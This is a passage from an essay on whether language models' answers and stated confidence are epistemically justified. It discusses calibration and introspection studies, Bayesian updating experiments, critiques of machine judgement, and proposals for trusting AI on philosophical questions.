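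Fully trained assistants do respond to the source of a claim. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions along with passages that contained the answers. Both models stated higher confidence when the passage came from a reputable source than when it came from an anonymous post or a private individual. Their accuracy and calibration didn't always improve along with their confidence.

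Goldman calls a process conditionally reliable if it yields mostly true beliefs when it starts from true ones, as good reasoning does. A model could be conditionally reliable in this way and still give false answers on a subject that most authors get wrong. For a reliabilist, then, the justification of its answers depends partly on how reliable those authors were. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two models may have learned the same answer from the same web pages. Two chick sexers who examine a bird separately are much more independent.

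A model's competence comes only partly from testimony. When developers reward it for solving mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, it acquires something closer to a skill. A single answer can draw on both, and a reader usually can't tell which parts came from which.

### Mistakes that teach the model nothing

A chick sexer who lost 35 cents for misjudging a chick could look at the next one more carefully, but a deployed language model usually keeps the same weights however many mistakes it makes. A user's correction affects the rest of that conversation, but the next user may well get the same wrong answer. Marchal and colleagues describe current models' memory as limited and expect future systems to accumulate knowledge as they work, without retraining.

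During training, a model can get plenty of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein require, but it may get none once it is in use. This matters most when circumstances change. A doctor who notices that a new strain of a disease looks different can adjust, while a model with fixed weights keeps giving the old answer until its developers replace it or supply newer information.

Access to feedback also affects whether a judgement can lose its justification. Kahneman's impressions of officer candidates lost theirs once he had seen figures showing that his predictions were poor. When a model repeats an error after a thousand complaints, the complaints have reached its developers but not the model, so it is the developers who would be unreasonable to keep trusting the model.

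A model's test record is better evidence about its next answer than a human learner's record of the same length, provided the next question resembles those in the test. A learner's results go out of date as she improves or gets tired, but a model with the same weights and instructions will behave much as it did in testing. Developers can also ask it far more questions than a person would be willing to answer.

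### What a model can report about itself

A working chick sexer knows roughly how accurate she is. Researchers have studied whether language models can similarly estimate their own accuracy. An early paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), tested this in Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters.

The researchers had a model propose an answer, then asked it whether that answer was true. They called the probability it gave to "True" P(True). P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and worked better when the researchers first showed the model several of its own attempts at the question. However, the models tended to overestimate the probability that their own answers were true.

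The second measure, P(IK), is the probability that "I know". The researchers trained the model to predict, from the question alone, how often its own answers would be right. A model trained this way only on trivia could also distinguish the mathematics, programming and story-completion questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but its predictions were poorly calibrated on these new tasks.

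A model could predict its own success well by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models that were about equally capable but trained on different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. The difference was small, so most of the models' apparent self-knowledge may have been knowledge of which questions are hard.

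*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence that 30 models stated with their word probabilities. When each model's results were averaged over whole tasks, the two measures had a correlation of 0.48. Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135, so one measure explains about 2% of the variation in the other. This is partly because many models give nearly every answer a confidence of 8 or 10 out of 10, which leaves little variation to explain. Models tuned to follow instructions had a calibration error of 0.287 for stated confidence, compared with 0.191 for models that had only been pretrained.

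If a model's stated confidence follows neither the word probabilities nor the truth very closely, it may follow the model's commitment to its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, adapted an experiment in which a rat chooses left or right according to a smell and then decides whether to keep waiting for a reward. A model answered a question and stated its confidence before being told that it could either give the answer to a user or say "I don't know".

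Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and confidence scale. The word probabilities showed no such gap.

The gap alone doesn't prove much. If stated confidence were a rough estimate of correctness, and the model withheld every answer below some cutoff, confidence would still predict the decision to answer better than it predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the word probabilities could account for. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, what remained still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness slightly worse than chance, with a median of 0.49. Four reasoning models showed a similar gap, although their word probabilities are a poorer measure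 of the evidence for an answer.

Kumaran also studied Gemma 4, one of Google's open models. A simple classifier could use the model's internal activity just after it answered to predict whether it would later withhold the answer (AUROC 0.94), but was much worse at predicting whether the answer was right (0.66). *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, which found that stated confidence and word probabilities are partly independent readings of one internal state. That state was also only modestly informative about correctness.

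This evidence suggests that "I'm 90% sure" mostly means the model will keep its answer if questioned. People also use the phrase this way, but a user who takes it to mean a 90% chance that the answer is correct may be misled.

### Looking inward

An internalist wants to know whether a model has any access to its own states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Anthropic's Claude models. He recorded the internal activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. In one example, the model reported something related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best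 settings, and Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that such results show introspection. A model might notice that something is odd without representing the oddity as a change in its own processing. They added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, with nothing injected into its internal activity. Four models with public weights often reported these as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. The researchers couldn't test Claude, so Claude may do better. They also note that people often invent explanations of their own behaviour, and that research on human introspection has produced largely negative results.

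Part of this dispute is about definitions. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) counts a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause it. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, set a stricter standard, requiring the process behind the report to be more reliable than any an outsider could use with equal or less computation. In their experiments, models guessed their own temperature setting, which controls how randomly they choose words, no better than they guessed other models' settings.

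*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the evidence on privileged access is mixed. It describes an experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues in which a model learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour could. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports that leading models have privileged access to how they will behave, but that this ability doesn't carry over easily between tasks.

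A user deciding whether to rely on an answer doesn't need the model to have privileged access, because an accurate confidence figure is just as useful if an outsider could have produced it. Privileged access matters more to an internalist, who thinks a justified belief requires access to one's reasons. But no human expert has full access either, and the nurses who couldn't name their cues still had good grounds to trust their hunches. A model that notices one change in five probably has too little access to add much to its justification, though the experiment tested an unnatural kind of change rather than the ordinary process of answering a question.

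### Strengths that don't predict each other

People's abilities tend to go together in familiar ways. A medical exam covers only a sample of what a doctor needs to know, but a student who passes has probably learned much of the rest. This inference is weaker for a model, because experience with people doesn't prepare us to predict its strengths and weaknesses.

In the study by Kim and colleagues, which was designed to test something else, GPT-4o with no supporting passage got 94% of trivia questions right but only 24% of school mathematics problems, and its average stated confidence was 92% on both. A person who knew that much trivia would seldom fail three quarters of the mathematics problems, and would surely notice that they were harder. The model apparently had to answer without writing out its working. It also dates from 2024, and newer reasoning models are much better at such problems.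 Still, neither its success at trivia nor its stated confidence indicated that it would do badly at mathematics.

Changing the format of a question can also make a model less reliable. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one of the options in a multiple-choice question with "none of the above", their models became significantly less accurate and less well calibrated. KataGo's failures against large rings of stones were more extreme, since the program played far better than any human in ordinary positions.

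Human expertise is also uneven, as Kahneman and Klein's financial analyst shows. But people have had a long time to learn where other people are often weak, and professions have built their exams and licences around that knowledge. Buijsman's requirement to count only similar cases is therefore harder to meet for a model. Two questions that look alike to a doctor may not be alike for the model, so a hospital has to test the model on the exact task it will perform.

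### Confidence and new evidence

On one common view, a belief is justified when it fits the thinker's evidence. Bayesian epistemology makes this precise by treating beliefs as probabilities. Evidence $E$ confirms a hypothesis $H$ if it raises the probability of $H$, so that $P(H \mid E) > P(H)$. It disconfirms $H$ if it lowers that probability, and is irrelevant to $H$ if the probability stays the same.

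Kim and colleagues tested whether language models follow these rules. They took questions with a supporting passage and altered the passage in several ways. The table shows the results for GPT-4o on 200 science questions.

| What the model received | Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 92.5% | 73.0% | 0.195 |
| The supporting passage | 98.6% | 91.5% | 0.073 |
| About half of it | 94.8% | 82.0% | 0.128 |
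| All of it, plus sentences contradicting half of it | 97.7% | 90.5% | 0.072 |
| A version contradicting every sentence | 87.5% | 67.5% | 0.200 |
| A passage about a different question | 86.1% | 70.0% | 0.171 |
| The right answer, reached by a guess or vague memory | 90.2% | 88.0% | 0.040 |

Good evidence raised confidence in both models on all three sets of questions, as the rule for confirmation requires. Conflicting evidence should have lowered confidence but didn't do so reliably, and only GPT-4o's stated confidence fell significantly. Irrelevant passages also lowered confidence, though they should have had no effect. Kim and colleagues also conclude that the models fail to recognise evidence that is right only by luck.

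The test has a weakness, however, because the Bayesian rules concern a single hypothesis, while the researchers measured the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, and that answer could change. Suppose a perfectly rational reader is 90% sure that the answer is "nitrogen", then reads a passage she trusts which says it is "oxygen". She might switch to "oxygen" and be 95% sure. Her confidence in her answer would have risen, although the passage strongly disconfirmed her original belief. Something similar happened when GPT-3.5 was given misleading working in mathematics: its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3% while its confidence rose from 74% to 93%. Relying on the working was a mistake, but a trusting student might have done the same.

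Some of the other differences from human learners look fairly sensible. GPT-4o was overconfident without a passage, and an irrelevant one lowered its confidence to nearer its actual accuracy. It also used the lucky guesses to get more answers right without becoming more confident, which is reasonable when the source admits to guessing.

GPT-3.5 provides clearer evidence of a fault. An irrelevant passage lowered its accuracy on science questions from 67% to 53%. An answer that changes because of an irrelevant passage doesn't fit the evidence, even when it happens to be right. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only 3 points, which could be chance with 200 questions. The experiment covers only these two older models. People don't follow the Bayesian rules very closely either, as Kahneman's faith in his interviews shows.

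### Is it judgement at all?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that a language model forms no beliefs and makes no judgements, so it is a mistake to ask whether its judgements are justified. They describe the model as taking a random walk on an enormous graph, and its apparent conclusion as only the place where the walk stops. The graph's points are tokens, and its links carry the probabilities of moving from one token to the next.

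Quattrociocchi and colleagues divide human judgement into seven stages, from perception to values, and find a "fault line" at each. For example, people start from what they see and hear, while a model that receives only a transcript may take the threat "say that again and see what happens" as neutral. People also monitor their own uncertainty and can decline to judge, whereas models, on this account, lack that ability entirely and always have to produce something. They warn of a condition they call "Epistemia", in which plausible language replaces evaluation and users feel that they know something without having done the work of judging. They think this happens even when the answers are accurate.

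The random walk fairly describes how a model writes, but not how it computes the probabilities. Similarly, describing a grandmaster's game as a walk from position to position wouldn't show whether she understood chess.

The claim about uncertainty is easier to test, and Kumaran's results count against the strong version of it. All eight of his models withheld some answers, more often when the answer was wrong. In Gemma 4, pushing the internal activity in a direction associated with stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answers. So some statements of uncertainty reflect an internal signal that also affects behaviour. The results are still consistent with a weaker version of the claim, because that signal predicted whether the model would withhold an answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct.

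A functionalist would say that a state is a belief, whatever it is made of, if it responds to evidence and guides what the system says and does. The state in Gemma 4 meets part of this description. Whether it meets enough depends on how strict the functionalist is. One who requires beliefs to be consistent across many situations could still say no, because an irrelevant passage can change a model's answers so much.

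Marchal and colleagues define an epistemic AI agent as a system that pursues goals, such as acquiring information, without sustained human input, and that changes what people know or have access to. They accept that scholars dispute whether such systems have justified beliefs, but set the question aside because they think the systems' effects matter more for ethics and safety. In a footnote they align themselves with functionalism and reliabilism, on which a system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth, if it tracks the truth reliably. Their focus on effects doesn't refute Quattrociocchi and colleagues, because a system could greatly change what people know without judging anything.

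"Epistemia" is most convincing as a warning to users. But accepting an answer without evaluating it is reasonable when people have grounds to trust the source, as they do when they take a doctor's word or follow Google Maps around a traffic jam. The fluency of an answer doesn't give them such grounds.

### People who sound sure

The comparison with people holds up rather well here. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a mock trial in which jurors found confident witnesses more credible and more expert. In a later experiment, participants were more likely to believe a highly confident eyewitness to an accident than a cautious one. They needed experience before they began to discount confidence that had proved unjustified.

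A witness or an adviser can gain from sounding surer than she should, because her audience can't check the claim and rewards confidence. A chat assistant gains for the same reason when reward models score unhedged answers above hedged ones. Models also learn to write from people, whose writing contains many examples of overconfidence, so overconfidence in a model isn't by itself a sign of an alien kind of mind.

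The eyewitness experiment also suggests why the problem can persist. People started to discount confidence after they had seen that it was misplaced. Someone who asks an assistant about a medieval treaty can't learn this way if she never finds out whether the answer was right.

### Questions without an answer key

For some questions, nobody can find out whether an answer is right. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, observes that a long-range forecast is hard to check now, but researchers can at least grade similar forecasts over shorter periods. Philosophy, and especially ethics, never gets this kind of feedback, which is also why philosophers' own claim to expertise was doubtful. Yet AI systems may have to answer such questions. Carlsmith's main example is manipulation, where a very capable system would have to decide which ways of influencing people are acceptable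 in situations that people may not understand.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog describes Carl Shulman's proposal to train several superintelligent systems with different habits of reasoning. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions and another to simplicity. Developers would then see which habits worked best in mathematics, science and forecasting, where answers can be checked, and trust the systems with those habits on questions whose answers can't be checked.

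Bentham's Bulldog uses an analogy with human evolution to suggest that an AI system's general reasoning ability might extend to philosophy. Evolution never selected people for getting philosophy right, but they evolved a general ability to reason and now seem to know some things that no experiment could verify, such as that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with a false appearance of age.

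Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that good reasoning may differ between science and ethics. In science it may consist largely of finding simple theories that fit the data, while in ethics a reasoner who starts from the wrong intuitions may never reach the right view. He answers that no other method seems likely to get closer. In a comment at Forethought, which published the essay, a reader replies that people can do better than extrapolate by allowing for known differences between the domains and asking whether a system's principles of reasoning are plausible in themselves. This seems right, although people would then be using their own philosophical judgement, which the plan was supposed to improve on.

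One system might give up a principle whenever it conflicts with a strong intuition about a case, while another keeps the principle and rejects the intuition. They might do equally well in physics, where an experiment settles the conflict, but they could disagree completely on the footbridge problem, and their records in physics would give no reason to prefer either. Carlsmith adds that good philosophy may be partly specific to human beings, with no single correct method that every reasoner would discover. But he thinks some habits that have worked elsewhere, such as a preference for simple theories, can carry over.

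Smaller experiments give some idea of what to expect. The model trained on trivia to predict which questions it could answer kept some of that ability in mathematics and programming, but its confidence figures were no longer accurate. RLCR models also had a much larger calibration error on unfamiliar datasets than on the kind of question they were trained on. Researchers could measure this loss of accuracy because the new questions had known answers. So a good record on checkable questions is some reason to listen to a system's philosophical arguments, but a poor reason to accept its stated confidence in the conclusions.

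Shulman's proposal would face a further problem if training on checkable questions damaged other kinds of thinking. Inspecting Intelligence's *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* suggests that heavy RLVR might do this by narrowing the range of ideas a model produces, teaching it not to admit uncertainty, and making its writing harder to follow. If so, a version saved earlier in training might be better at philosophy than the finished model.

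The evidence so far is indirect. In some studies, models trained with RLVR solved more problems than their pretrained versions when each had a single attempt, but fewer when each had many. Other researchers dispute this. OpenAI's o3 also gave false answers to 33% of a set of questions about people, up from 16% for its predecessor o1. But o1 was a reasoning model too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR.

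Inspecting Intelligence gives several reasons for doubt. Preference training had already made models' answers less varied before RLVR became common, and some of the answers lost were bad. Training may also make unusual ideas rarer without removing them, in which case better prompts could recover some. Philosophy takes more than new ideas, and RLVR probably helps a model hold a long argument together and check its steps.

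Nobody appears to have compared versions of a model with different amounts of RLVR on such work. In one proposed test, trained philosophers would grade the reasoning in an answer and ignore its verdict. This would have the same weakness as training on approval, because philosophers may prefer the kinds of arguments they already make. Another test would use questions with a false premise, such as why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent. Gödel did not prove this, so a grader can tell whether the model identified the error without deciding which moral theory is correct.
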